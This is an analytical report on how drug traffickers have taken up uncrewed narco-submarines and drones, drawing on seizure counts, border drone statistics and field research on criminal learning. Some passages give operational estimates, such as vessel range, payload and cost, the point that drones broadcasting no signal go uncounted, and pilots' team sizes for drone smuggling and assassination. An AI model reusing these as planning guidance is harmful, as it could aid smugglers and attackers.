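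Both vessels that the French navy stopped in the Atlantic in November 2026 had crews, according to Naval News and CBS News' *Suspected "narco sub" intercepted in Atlantic Ocean but no drugs found* (2026). The second had no drugs aboard, but prosecutors suspected it because of its location, its missing flag and objects found on it.

The most widely repeated error concerns a seizure by India in November 2024. Indian authorities said at the time that they had found more than five tonnes of methamphetamine on a fishing boat from Myanmar and arrested its six crew members. The smugglers had used a Starlink terminal to navigate. AFP's report, as carried by CBS News, included a claim that Indian police had seized methamphetamine worth $4.25 billion near the Andaman and Nicobar Islands in a vessel "steered remotely by Starlink", the first known narco-submarine operated that way. The Maritime Executive,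 which drew on AFP's reporting, also counted the Indian find among earlier drones. Because the boat had a crew aboard, the case should not count as an uncrewed vessel.

### Progress in range and payload

| Found | State | Range | Payload | Guidance | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Boca Raton, 1988 | Towed craft | That of the towing boat | Unclear | None of its own | Unclear |
| Off the Galápagos, 2005 | In use, loaded | That of the towing boat | 2,500 kg aboard | None of its own | Eight Colombian fishermen |
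| Chocó, 2014 | Prototype in an abandoned camp | Up to 50 km | Up to 200 kg | Apparently pre-programmed | Nobody named |
| Near Cádiz, 2022 | One finished, two not | Up to 50 km | 150–200 kg | GPS and remote control | Eight people arrested; French buyers |
| Italy, 2024 | Small craft, seized | Not reported | Not reported | Remotely piloted | An international network |
| Off Tayrona, 2025 | At sea, on trial, empty | 930–1,480 km | 1,500 kg (estimate) | GPS, with a satellite link | Gulf Clan |

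If the estimates are right, the Tayrona vessel had 19 to 30 times the range of the earlier self-propelled craft and 7.5 times the payload. Multiplying payload by distance gives a rough measure of transport capacity. A Cádiz craft could do 10 tonne-kilometres on a trip, and the Tayrona vessel 1,400 to 2,200. The crewed narco-submarine that reached Galicia in 2019 carried 3,068 kg for nearly 6,500 km, or about 20,000 tonne-kilometres, so even the best uncrewed vessel had only about a tenth of the capacity a crewed one had already shown.

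Much of the apparent progress across these vessels may simply be the difference between two routes. The Cádiz craft had a short range because their customers wanted to cross a narrow strait. Payload did not rise steadily either, as the towed submersible of 2005 held more than the Tayrona vessel could. RUSI sees the series as steady refinement by criminal networks, which would be fair if the same people, or people who learned from them, had built all of the craft. But nobody has shown any link between a father and son in Andalusia and a shipyard on the Caribbean coast.

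The Chocó prototype preceded the Tayrona trial by about ten and a half years, and twelve years after the prototype there is still no proven delivery by a long-range uncrewed vessel. Crewed narco-submarines also developed slowly. Ramirez and Bunker report that Colombia's navy seized the first in 1993 and that JIATF-South, the US-led task force that tracks drug traffic in the region, first detected a self-propelled one at sea in 2006. That 13-year gap partly reflects how hard anyone was looking. Still, a decade or more between a first vessel and regular sightings at sea would not be unusual for this trade.

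### Failures or unseen successes

A seized vessel proves that somebody built it. It is weaker evidence that it works, because a tip can lead police to a workshop whether or not its vessels are seaworthy. Seizures also don't show how many other vessels got through.

There is a case that traffickers' attempts at uncrewed vessels have failed. Every self-propelled uncrewed vessel with a well-documented seizure was unfinished, abandoned or without drugs. Woolston and Shuldiner (2025) report in *Under the Radar* that narco-submarine interceptions were near a record high in 2024, so navies were catching vessels, but the first long-range uncrewed one turned up only the next year, and it was empty. It has no known successor. US strikes on drug boats, which began in September 2025, made crewing one far more dangerous and should have pushed traffickers towards automation, but crews were still crossing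 the Atlantic in November 2026. That last point is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a mechanic on board matters most on a long ocean crossing.

Colombia's navy, however, told Diálogo Américas that such a vessel "cannot be considered a device in development" and that traffickers were "surely already" using it in various parts of the world. The same article describes the Tayrona vessel as under construction and testing. The navy gave no examples and has an interest in a threat that calls for new equipment, so its statement deserves less weight than Hernández's more specific account of small loads. Its claim is still plausible, because a successful run leaves nothing for the police to find except perhaps an empty hull. In March 2023 Spanish authorities found the Poseidon, a crewed 23-metre narco-submarine, empty in a Galician estuary at the far end of its route, with speedboats nearby,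 and concluded that it had probably delivered its cargo. The Tayrona vessel was also empty, but it was at the start of the route, where a trial is a more likely explanation than a completed delivery.

RUSI takes the lack of drugs as a sign that the builders understood the risk of a breakdown. It would be foolish to put more than $2 million worth of cocaine, at Colombian prices, into an unproven boat, so a trial without drugs isn't a failure in itself. *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* calls the seizure a strategic victory for the cartel, arguing that it lost a prototype but learned how well the security forces can detect one. If the cameras were transmitting, an operator could have watched the navy boats arrive and noted the time and place. But that wouldn't show how the vessel was detected, which could have been by radar, by a patrol or through an informer in the shipyard. The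 article's prediction that the next vessel will be even harder to find therefore does not follow.

The absence of loaded captures sets a rough limit on the number of loaded uncrewed voyages. If navies stop a share s of all loaded voyages and are as likely to stop an uncrewed vessel as a crewed one, the chance that n uncrewed voyages all escape is (1 − s)ⁿ. By June 2012, JIATF-South had documented 214 voyages by semi-submersibles and disrupted 45 of them, or 21%. At that rate, 13 loaded voyages would have less than a 5% chance of all getting through. But the task force could only count voyages that somebody noticed, so the true share is lower. If it is 5%, it would take 59 voyages to bring the chance that low, and if it is 2%, it would take 149. The lack of captures therefore rules out a large fleet but not a few dozen trips, which would count as routine use.

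Breakdowns provide another check, which does not depend on patrols. If 59 loaded vessels had set out and one in ten had lost its engine, about six would have been left adrift, each with up to 1.5 tonnes of cocaine and nobody aboard to sink it. People have found derelict narco-submarines, including one that broke in two in January 2025 while a fishing boat was towing it towards a Spanish port, and another that washed ashore in Sierra Leone that March. But nobody has reported finding one with both an autopilot and a cargo. Some would sink in bad weather first, and a fisherman who found 1,500 kg of cocaine might well not call the police. Even so, it would be somewhat unlikely for several dozen long voyages to produce no such report.

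## What counts of drones and narco-submarines show about the pace of uptake

Police and navies have caught hundreds of narco-submarines, almost all with a crew. US agencies have counted tens of thousands of aerial drones near the Mexican border, and researchers have listed more than two hundred drone attacks inside Mexico. These figures are the best evidence of how quickly traffickers adopted each machine. But the people who compile them count different things, and the meaning of at least one well-known number has changed as journalists and analysts repeated it.

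### Narco-submarines

Woolston and Shuldiner analysed 240 narco-submarine seizures for InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers organised crime in Latin America. More than half of the vessels came from hidden shipyards on Colombia's Pacific coast, according to Latin Times. H. I. Sutton keeps a similar list, compiled from official press releases and local news. His *200th 'Narco Submarine'*, an undated Covert Shores post from several years ago, describes the 200th entry, a vessel that the US Coast Guard caught in the eastern Pacific. The two lists surely overlap, so adding them would count many vessels twice.

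Yearly totals are less complete. Authorities intercepted 33 narco-submarines in 2019, or nearly three a month, according to Marine Industry News' *Colombia's narco-submarines now 'commonplace'*. Woolston and Shuldiner report that the number for 2024 was close to a record, and that eight of the vessels seized in 2024 and 2025 were trying to cross an ocean. No comparable total for all of 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Colombia's navy counted seven semi-submersibles between July and early December 2025, or about 1.4 a month. That is about half the pace of 2019, but the navy may have been counting over a smaller area.

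The known cases from 2026 give no sign of a switch to uncrewed vessels. In June, Colombian and Costa Rican forces seized 2.6 tonnes of cocaine from a semi-submersible off Cabo Matapalo in Costa Rica and arrested three people, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Interceptan semisumergible con 2.6 toneladas de cocaína en el Pacífico* (2026). Colombia's defence minister said that intelligence linked the cargo to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). No group in Mexico has more recorded drone attacks to its name than the CJNG, yet its cocaine apparently still travelled with a crew. (The seller may have chosen the vessel.)

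Sutton reasoned that if authorities had caught or found 200 vessels, the true number was probably over a thousand, which puts the interception rate below 20%. JIATF-South's record gives almost the same upper limit, 21%. This agreement may not mean much, since Sutton does not explain how he got from 200 to a thousand.

The amount of cocaine the vessels would have carried puts a lower limit on the interception rate. Sutton's post implies a typical load of about 1.5 tonnes at the time. If authorities caught 5% of the voyages in 2019, the 33 seizures imply 660 voyages and 990 tonnes. That is more than half of the roughly 1,800 tonnes that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated for world output that year, which seems too much given how much cocaine travels in containers and go-fast boats. At 1%, the vessels would have carried nearly 5,000 tonnes, which is impossible because it far exceeds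 world output. The rate for crewed vessels was therefore probably between 5% and 20%, and the "tiny fraction" that the US government reportedly believes in can't be as low as 1%.

### Correcting for unequal detection

If uncrewed vessels are harder to catch than crewed ones, seizures understate their share of the traffic. Suppose that authorities seize u uncrewed and c crewed vessels, and that they catch a proportion q_u of uncrewed voyages and q_c of crewed ones. Each seized vessel then stands for 1/q voyages, so the true share of voyages without a crew is

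(u / q_u) / (u / q_u + c / q_c).

In a hypothetical case, navies catch 1 uncrewed vessel and 29 crewed ones. If they catch the same percentage of each type, uncrewed vessels make 1 in 30 voyages, or 3%. If they catch 1% of uncrewed voyages and 5% of crewed ones, the counts imply 100 uncrewed voyages and 580 crewed ones, so the uncrewed share is 15%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so rates of 4% and 20% would give the same share. For uncrewed vessels to make up half of the traffic, crewed ones would have to be 29 times as easy to catch.

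The table applies the formula to the invented case and to two real comparisons with the Tayrona vessel.

| Vessels seized | Equal rates | Crewed 5 times easier to catch | Crewed 10 times easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 uncrewed, 29 crewed (invented) | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| Tayrona vessel, 240 in InSight Crime's analysis | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Tayrona vessel, 7 in late 2025 | 13% | 42% | 59% |

The two real comparisons are skewed in opposite directions. The 240 seizures cover years when traffickers may have had no long-range uncrewed vessel to send, which makes the uncrewed share look too small. The bottom row makes it look too large, because it compares the one uncrewed find with only a few months of crewed ones. Both rows also inflate the share by counting an empty vessel on trial as a smuggling voyage. If only loaded vessels count, u is zero and the formula gives zero at any ratio, so the limit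 of a few dozen voyages, worked out earlier from the absence of loaded captures, is the better guide.

When only one uncrewed vessel has been caught, chance affects the estimate as much as differences in detection do. Even if crewed and uncrewed vessels are equally easy to catch, one uncrewed vessel among 30 is compatible with a true share of 0.1% to 17%, at the 95% confidence level. If crewed vessels are five times easier to catch, the range becomes 0.4% to 51%.

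The true ratio is hard to estimate. The lack of informers aboard and the under-recording of small loads would raise it. Breakdowns that leave a loaded vessel adrift would lower it, and Sutton expects the two kinds to be equally hard to detect. A ratio of five is probably too high for a vessel like the Tayrona, but it may not be for the small craft that cross narrow straits.

### Drone flights at the US border

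Aerial drones leave far more traces. Mexican authorities first warned about traffickers' drones in 2010, and US authorities detected 150 of them crossing the border from 2012 to 2014, according to Small Wars Journal. Every later figure is much larger, but the agencies did not always count crossings.

| Period | Number | Per month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 150 | 4 | Drones crossing the border |
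| 2023 | 45,000 | 3,750 | Detections along the border |
| 2023 | about 2,500 | 210 | Incursions into US airspace |
| Nine months to July 2024 | 37,000 | 4,100 | Sightings at the border |
| Early 2024 | none given | over 1,000 | Incursions, by a general's estimate |
| July–December 2024 | 27,000 | 4,500 | Flights by suspected drug drones |
| 2026 to mid-November | over 30,000 | over 2,800 | Suspicious flights |

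US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) recorded 45,000 drone detections in 2023, of which 2,500 were incursions (DroneXL, 2024). Compared with the 50 crossings a year in 2012–2014, using detections gives an apparent 900-fold rise in drone traffic, while using incursions gives a 50-fold rise. The difference between the two comes from a change in what CBP was counting, and some of the 50-fold rise must come from better sensors.

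The estimate of over 1,000 a month comes from General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, in testimony to Congress in early 2024. It is about five times the CBP figure for the year before, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two. *Illicit Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that many of Guillot's drones belong to hobbyists or are otherwise harmless. According to The Blaze, Guillot said that most belonged to "spotters" looking for gaps in the patrols, that a smaller number were probably carrying narcotics, and that some were the US government's own. So even a perfect count of incursions would overstate smuggling, perhaps by a lot.

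The newest national figure is more than 30,000 suspicious flights in 2026, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave to the House of Representatives that November, according to unomásuno's *EE.UU. detecta más de 30 mil vuelos de drones* (2026). The headline of El Imparcial's *Los cárteles usan drones comerciales para vigilar a agentes fronterizos* (2026) presents this as a warning. *Registra EU menos vuelos de narcodrones en frontera en 2026* (Montañez Romero, 2026) compares the figure with the 27,000 flights in the second half of 2024 and reports a fall. That is the better reading, because the monthly rate dropped by more than a third if officials counted the same way both times. Local figures may differ. KOGO News' *Cartel Drones Increase At Border* (2026) reports more than 1,500 incursions around San Diego and Tijuana in the past couple of years, or roughly 60 a month.

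A fall in detections may also mean that traffickers have learned to avoid the sensors. Balke, of the El Paso police, told senators that drones that broadcast no signal are never counted, according to DroneXL (2026). The cartels' aircraft range from $500 consumer models to $60,000 agricultural machines that can lift 200 kilograms, according to the same article. If the better-equipped groups have stopped broadcasting, the detected drones increasingly belong to more careless groups.

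US forces have begun shooting drones down. Northern Command said in early September 2026 that it had destroyed more than 300 cartel drones that year, 100 of them in August (Nwafor, 2026, *US shoots down over 300 cartel drones along Mexico border*). At the year's average rate there would have been about 23,000 suspicious flights by then, so the military stopped just over 1% of them. The share is about 4% using Guillot's figure of 1,000 incursions a month and about 18% using CBP's rate for 2023. The August jump probably came from more weapons at the border rather than more drones, since nothing suggests that flights tripled in a month.

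Drug seizures give firmer evidence of smuggling, because there is little doubt about the purpose of a drone carrying drugs. Mexico News Daily's *US official claims cartels are conducting thousands of drone ops* reports that Willoughby, a Homeland Security official, told senators that CBP had seized thousands of pounds of hard drugs from thousands of cross-border drone flights since 2019. In the second half of 2024 alone it seized more than 1,200 pounds (544 kg), mostly methamphetamine as far as the testimony indicates. This is routine use, whatever the true number of flights.

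### Flights into prisons

Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). That was 13% fewer than the 1,712 recorded the year before, which was a rise of 43%, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents*. The ministry's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines an incident as any drone that staff see, including one that crashes or takes photographs. Several drones at once count as one incident, and a drone that staff only hear does not count.

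The ministry first published these numbers in its *HMPPS Annual Digest 2024 to 2025* and warns that a rise may come from more focused reporting. Richards (2025), in *Prisons*, a written answer to Parliament, added that sightings are not definitive evidence of deliveries and that the ministry withholds delivery figures for security reasons. The 43% rise could therefore be entirely real or largely due to closer attention, and outsiders cannot tell which. The fall in 2026 is also ambiguous. Drug finds rose by 1% that year, but they depend on how hard staff search.

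Drones do supply prisons. England's Chief Inspector of Prisons found in 2025 that they were making regular deliveries to Manchester and Long Lartin, two jails that hold some of the country's most dangerous men, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Drugs continue to be smuggled into UK prisons by drone*. The Ministry of Justice does not intend to publish the digest after this edition and is reviewing how it will release prison security figures, so the series may soon become harder to follow.

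### Armed drones in Mexico

In October 2017, Mexican federal police stopped a vehicle and found a quadcopter with a home-made bomb attached, one of the first armed drones in criminal hands. According to CSIS, the CJNG was using armed drones against its rivals by 2020.

*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counts 221 incidents over those five years, 27 of which killed a total of 77 people. The researchers work at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security. They relied on public information, chiefly the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), so the count leaves out unreported attacks.

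Håvard Haugstvedt found only 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), compared with 221 in the NCITE report. Most of the gap seems to come from how many attacks by unknown groups each study includes. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the NCITE report (2026), 136 of the 221 incidents (62%) have no named perpetrator. Of the other 85, the CJNG accounts for 49% and La Nueva Familia Michoacana for 33%, compared with 41% and 32% in Haugstvedt's study. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on who is responsible.

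A short burst of incidents can also produce a misleading trend. NCITE recorded 6 incidents by La Nueva Familia Michoacana in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, but 15 of the 20 took place within 72 hours in March 2024. If those 15 are counted as one campaign, the series becomes 6, 6 and 2, and the surge in 2024 disappears.

Many accounts give a much higher figure than either study, of over 260 attacks in 2023. *Importing Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by William Liffick and Peter Forster, refers to "over 260 incidents". The number comes from a slide in the Mexican government's security briefing of 22 August 2023 (Gobierno de México, *Informe de Seguridad*, 2023). The slide counts explosive devices that the authorities located, destroyed or detonated, rather than attacks. Of the devices found by 21 August, 260 were for use with drones. Thirty drone bombs found in a workshop would presumably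 add thirty to the total, while a drone attack in which every bomb exploded might add nothing.

The figure then changed in stages. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) called the devices "incidents", but noted that the figures might include only bombs that had failed to explode. CSIS called them drone attacks and assigned them to the first half of the year. The Associated Press story *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* (ABC News, 2024) gave "at least 260 in 2023". CBS News also reported 556 as the total for all explosive devices, but the slide shows 556 in the ground and 822 altogether. The unit makes a large difference even for a single episode. For the three days in March 2024, NCITE counts 15 incidents and more than 20 bombs, while Liffick and Forster count forty bombs.

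The slide is still useful for judging the pace because it also covers bombs unrelated to drones. If soldiers were simply searching harder, they should have found more of both kinds.

| Devices found | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For drones | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 |
| In the ground | 353 | 245 | 975 | 556 |
| Drone devices as a share of all | 1% | 30% | 19% | 32% |

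Between 2020 and 2021, drone bombs rose twenty-fold while bombs in the ground fell by almost a third, which better searching cannot easily explain. If the rate of the first eight months had held, 2023 would have ended with about 407 drone bombs and 871 in the ground, 3.8 and 3.6 times the 2021 numbers. Nearly all of the growth in drone bombs after 2021 therefore matches a general growth in explosives, from heavier fighting, more thorough searches, or both. The shift toward drone bombs seems to have happened within about a year.

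### Two speeds

Criminals in Mexico went from the first armed drone on record to regular drone attacks in about four years. Smuggling by drone took longer to become routine. If it began in 2010, it took at most nine years, because CBP has counted thousands of flights since 2019. It may well have become routine earlier, when fewer people were looking. *Looming & Lethal* (2024), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes a steady take-up by Mexican groups since the early 2010s. Twelve years after the prototype of an uncrewed vessel with its own engine in Chocó, there is no good evidence that any group uses such vessels routinely, apart from small craft on short stretches.

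Visibility explains some of the difference. Haugstvedt argues that armed groups film and circulate their attacks because the publicity matters almost as much as the explosives. Smugglers want to go unnoticed. Attacks should therefore be recorded sooner and more completely than deliveries by air or sea, and the true gap between the speeds of uptake is smaller than the counts suggest.

Cost probably explains more. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), a summary of an NCITE webinar, notes that cartels treat drones as commodities. A gang can buy a $500 quadcopter, crash it, and try again the next night. CMCON estimates that a basic narco-submarine of wood and fibreglass costs about $150,000, 300 times as much, and replacing one after a failure may take months. Groups that can afford hundreds of trials will learn faster than those that can afford two or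 three.

The use of armed drones has also spread between countries, with a delay. Colombia recorded its first death from a drone attack in July 2024, about four years after the CJNG began using armed drones, and drone attacks killed at least 11 more people there in the first five months of 2025, according to CSIS. Insurgents from the National Liberation Army carried out most of those attacks, so the Colombian case may be better evidence about war than about trafficking.

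### How much still moves the old way

At sea, the older methods still carry large loads. In October 2026 Colombia's navy stopped two go-fast boats carrying more than nine tonnes of drugs between them, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Duro golpe al narcotráfico* (2026). The one in the Caribbean had 3.6 tonnes of cocaine, more than twice what the Tayrona vessel could have held. Radio Santa Fe's *Armada Nacional ha incautado 40,6 toneladas de estupefacientes durante este gobierno* (2026) reports that the navy seized 36,188 kg of cocaine between the change of government in August and 21 September, equal to about 24 full loads of the Tayrona vessel.

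Most drugs that cross from Mexico by land are hidden in legal cargo on trucks or in secret compartments in cars, and container ships carry drugs between continents, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026). Sabatino (2026) told Congress that CBP seized 255,243 pounds of drugs at the south-west border in the 2025 fiscal year, including 192,701 pounds, about three quarters, at land ports of entry. Officers do most of their searching at these ports, which inflates the ports' share of seizures.

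At the rate of late 2024, CBP would seize about 2,400 pounds of drugs a year from drones, or 0.9% of its total. The correction for unequal detection used for vessels also applies to weight. If drugs sent by drone are five times less likely to be caught than drugs sent another way, drones carry about 4.5% of the weight, and if they are twenty times less likely, drones carry 16%. Weight understates the importance of drones for fentanyl, since the 3.6 pounds of pills that CBP found on one drone in October 2023 were enough to kill tens of thousands of people. But drones would carry half of all drugs by weight only if their loads were more than a hundred times less likely to be caught.

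## What pilots, investigators and field researchers report about criminal skill

Counts of seizures and flights show how quickly traffickers adopted each machine, but not how anyone learned to build or fly it. The best evidence on that comes from former smugglers, the officers who chased them, and pilots who fly drones every day. Michael Kenney, an American political scientist, and Javier Guerrero Castro, a Colombian researcher who studies technology, have done detailed fieldwork on how smugglers acquire skill. Both finished their main studies before the first long-range uncrewed vessel was found, so their findings concern criminal learning in general.

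### Learning from a lost load

Kenney (2006), in *From Pablo to Osama*, used interviews with former traffickers to dispute the popular view that a few giant cartels ran Colombia's cocaine trade. The traffickers described many small, independent groups, each doing one job, such as refining, transport or laundering money. Brokers, relatives and friends connected them. A former sea smuggler whom Kenney calls Freddy knew only two people in his transport group and never met the bosses of the network. He had smuggled sugar and cloth for more than a decade before he moved into cocaine, so he brought most of his skill with him. At least one interviewee was in a federal prison in Florida at the time. Traffickers who got caught are not a fair sample, since those who were never caught may have learned the trade better.

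Kenney's earlier article, *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, uses ideas from research on ordinary companies to explain how Colombian drug trafficking organizations learn. When a result falls short of what members expected, they look for information, try alternatives and keep whatever works as a routine. That routine can outlast the person who devised it.

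Kenney's best example comes from Max Mermelstein, an American who organised cocaine flights for traffickers in Medellín. In late 1981 US authorities chased one of his planes for several hours, and the pilots threw the cargo, worth several million dollars, into the Gulf of Mexico before they landed. Mermelstein noticed that the packages floated. His team then practised dropping packages of flour at sea until they found a wrapping that survived the impact. The packers in Colombia needed further, more expensive trials before they could copy the wrapping. US authorities arrested Mermelstein in 1985, but the Medellín group went on using the method. Other groups adopted it, and some were apparently still using it around 2000.

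The story comes from Mermelstein's own memoir, and he may have exaggerated his part in it, but it is a plausible account of how a smuggler tests something new. Testing with flour let the team make its early mistakes without risking any cocaine. The builders of the Tayrona vessel, which was empty when Colombia's navy seized it, seem to have been at the same testing stage.

Groups also bought skills they lacked. When traffickers from Cali moved into heroin, they tested poppy varieties at different altitudes themselves but hired refiners from Mexico and the Far East. They paid US lawyers to study court cases to work out how the police had caught earlier shipments. One Cali organisation wrote a manual for the caretakers of its US drug houses, with advice on mowing the lawn and going to the cinema on Thursday nights.

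Police pressure set off many of these changes, but not all. Kenney notes that traffickers sometimes switched methods because a better one had appeared, and that higher profits drew them into heroin and into Europe. He also found that networks that kept their workers strictly apart to preserve secrecy had trouble learning from experience, because one group could not tell another what had gone wrong. An employer who tells his staff very little is safer from informers, as Reuter found in illegal gambling, but he also learns less from their mistakes.

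In the 1990s the authorities captured or killed many leaders of the Medellín and Cali groups, and hundreds of small groups took their place. Many of these left the last leg into the United States to Mexican traffickers, which cost them much of the profit but made them harder to find. Kenney's boldest claim is that the people in these small groups deliberately worked this way because they had learned that size attracts the police. Intelligence officers told him the same. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody had learned anything, because small, discreet groups would remain after the police removed the biggest and most visible ones.

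### Submarines without blueprints

In his doctoral thesis, *Maritime Interdiction in the War on Drugs in Colombia*, Guerrero Castro (2016) asked how smugglers came to build something as complicated as a submarine. He interviewed 17 officers and other members of the Colombian navy, visited four of its bases and spoke to four retired smugglers. He also read police intelligence reports and court rulings on extradition. A contact in the navy suggested most of the interviewees and checked the questions beforehand, and the US prison service refused him access to inmates. His account of the builders therefore comes mostly from the navy, police and courts.

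Guerrero Castro uses the term "outlaw innovation" for the way small, often temporary groups develop technology for their own use with whatever knowledge and materials they can find. The narco-submarines that Colombian forces seized between 1993 and 2000 varied widely in shape, materials and place of construction. He concludes that the builders shared only the idea of a vessel low enough in the water to escape notice. Each group then worked out its own version using local boatbuilding, parts from ordinary shops and some hired engineering.

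One set of extradition rulings shows which people such a project needed. A financier owned the vessels, the drugs and two building sites, one on Colombia's southern Pacific coast and the other in Ecuador. Some of the woodworkers and fibreglass workers served both sites. A mechanical engineer was in charge of systems such as the steering. The fibreglass supplier, who didn't belong to the group, supervised the fibreglass work at both sites. So even a group rich enough to run two yards apparently did not have a full set of specialists for each.

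Skill also spread when skilled people moved. Two people in La Guajira, in Colombia's far north, told Guerrero Castro that builders from the Pacific coast had made a vessel there, and one recalled that a builder had then married locally and opened a shop. This is hearsay, but it fits with the Cali traffickers bringing in refiners from abroad. Sailors also carried experience from one trip to the next. The navy complained that crews who sank their vessel and its cocaine used to go free for lack of evidence and could then sail again. When an uncrewed vessel sinks, its owners lose no experienced sailors, but they learn only what it transmitted, because no crew comes home to explain what went wrong.

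Kenney and Guerrero Castro disagree about why smugglers seem so inventive. Kenney attributes much of it to their organisation, since a small group with few layers of management can act quickly on what it learns. Guerrero Castro calls this a "fallacy of flexibility" that comes from studying only the smugglers. Navy mechanics also altered their boats to suit local conditions, and the coast guard turned smugglers' captured hulls into patrol craft. He thinks smugglers look inventive because many separate groups try different solutions to the same problem.

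Kenney's account implies that the groups that survive should get steadily better, while Guerrero Castro's implies patchy progress, in which a good design may disappear with the people who made it. *Narcosubs*, a short 2018 article by Guerrero Castro, reports that the navy captured the first electric narco-submarine in 2017 and that the only vessel it had caught since then looked like a step back. This limited evidence favours patchy progress, but one vessel is a small sample.

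The two men also give police pressure different weight. Small Wars Journal describes police and smugglers adapting to each other, with a "balloon effect" in which pressure on one route or method pushes the trade into another. Guerrero Castro accepts that pressure first pushed smugglers towards submarines, but argues that it cannot explain why the vessels differ so much from one another or how the idea spread.

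If criminals needed only the idea to build a crewless narco-submarine, the publicity around the Tayrona vessel should have helped them as much as a blueprint would. Seventeen months later, no copy has come to light. The idea may be of little use without rare skills. It may also be too early to tell, because it took about twelve years after the first seizure for the building of crewed narco-submarines to settle into regular areas on three stretches of coast.

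### What Ukrainian pilots thought a gang could do

Ukraine's armed forces have more experience with cheap drones than almost anyone. Between May and July 2025, Ginn and Goodwin asked serving Ukrainian pilots to assess a series of criminal tasks and estimate the money and people each would require. They do not say how many pilots they asked. The pilots did not fly any of the tasks, so their answers are informed estimates, and Ginn and Goodwin warn that they may not hold outside Ukraine.

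The first task was to fly 30 hand grenades across a state border. The pilots thought a gang could do it for $5,000 to $10,000, or $167 to $333 per grenade, but that it would not be profitable. A grenade costs $10 to $30 and sells in Sweden for €135 to €450, so the load would sell for €4,050 to €13,500. A gang would make money only near the top of that range, and only if it could get the grenades from the border to Sweden for very little. Drugs or cigarettes would be a better cargo. The same weight of cocaine, at €15,000 a kilogram, would be worth about €140,000, so the flight would cost well under a tenth of the load's value.

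The pilots thought it extremely unlikely that a gang would fly ten rifles over the border. Rifles are heavy, so the gang would need either several flights, with separate teams for each, or one large and noisy aircraft that border guards would probably notice. (Ginn and Goodwin give a minimum of three flights. Their own figure of one or two rifles per flight implies at least five.)

Smugglers have used large drones to carry guns across the border between Egypt and Israel. Israeli authorities intercepted at least ten drones carrying firearms in 2024, and one type of commercial delivery drone has brought over nine or ten rifles in a single flight. The pilots knew that a large drone could lift such a load, but they judged it too dangerous to fly one over Ukraine's border. The risk and reward are different in the desert. Militants want the weapons badly, and Israel had destroyed many of the tunnels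 under the Gaza border that used to supply them. Some press reports suggest that certain weapons also earn a good profit. Judgements like the pilots' are therefore much more useful on what a machine can carry and how many people it needs than on how much risk someone else will accept or what a buyer will pay.

The pilots estimated that killing a protected person in a city would take a team of about eight, with two operating the drone and six watching the target day and night. Costs varied widely with the circumstances, and a hired gunman could well be cheaper. They thought a drone would make sense mainly against someone a gunman could not reach, or for a gang that wanted to show off its power. Evidence from Mexico partly supports their view. Most of the drone attacks that Doctor and colleagues counted there killed nobody, which suggests that gangs use drones more to frighten people or drive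 them out than to kill a chosen person.

The pilots' figures make sea drones look more promising for smugglers than Ginn and Goodwin conclude. They expect that only the most sophisticated groups could afford a military sea drone, which carries up to 650 kilograms and costs up to $300,000. But they estimate that 500 kilograms of cocaine would be worth about $16.8 million wholesale in Britain, so even if a gang lost the craft on every trip, it would spend less than 2% of the cargo's value. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for anyone who already deals in half-tonne loads. The difficulty of operating at sea, which the pilots also stressed, is a more likely one. A sea drone could also carry about a hundred rifles, which largely removes the weight problem that made rifles unattractive to smuggle by air.

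The pilots were thinking of naval craft like those they knew from the Black Sea, but traffickers in Colombia had taken a different approach. RUSI reported that Colombia's navy captured an uncrewed vessel off Tayrona. It could carry more than twice the largest load the pilots considered. Its builders had put commercial electronics into a type of hull that local yards already made. Guerrero Castro had described this way of working in crewed vessels years earlier. Experts in one kind of machine can easily miss what people with a different craft tradition can build.

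The pilots dismissed some ideas altogether. They thought underwater drones would be too complicated and expensive to replace the divers who fix drugs to ships' hulls. Land drones can carry heavy loads, but using a person is still simpler because the drones have a range of about 20 kilometres and need fairly level ground.

### Whether skill is the bottleneck

Ginn and Goodwin mainly concluded from the exercise that the need for skilled people limits what gangs can do with drones. Anyone can buy motors, batteries and autopilots online, but using drones on a large scale also takes engineers, workshop staff, people who can modify the software, and good pilots. New parts and systems take weeks to a month to produce. As pilots, Ginn and Goodwin may be inclined to stress skill, but the extradition rulings also suggest that it is a limit, since the submarine builders shared specialists between their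 two yards.

The flights from Egypt are the best evidence against the pilots' view. Within about a year of the fighting that closed the tunnels, smugglers there had moved to commercial drones they had modified. Ginn and Goodwin don't identify who flew the drones or who trained the pilots. The skill may have been scarce, and militant groups or their suppliers may have paid a lot for it. Even so, scarcity did not hold the smugglers back for long once demand was high enough.

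How much skill matters also depends on the task. In Skopje, the capital of North Macedonia, organisers of illegal street races use drones to watch the traffic police, according to an officer whom Ginn and Goodwin interviewed. A hobbyist could do that. Ginn and Goodwin also cite a 2023 study of illicit economies in Africa, which found that groups first used drones for surveillance and propaganda and only later to deliver payloads. The harder tasks may have had to wait for better operators, but the order could also reflect cheap drones becoming able to lift more.

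### Skill from the war in Ukraine

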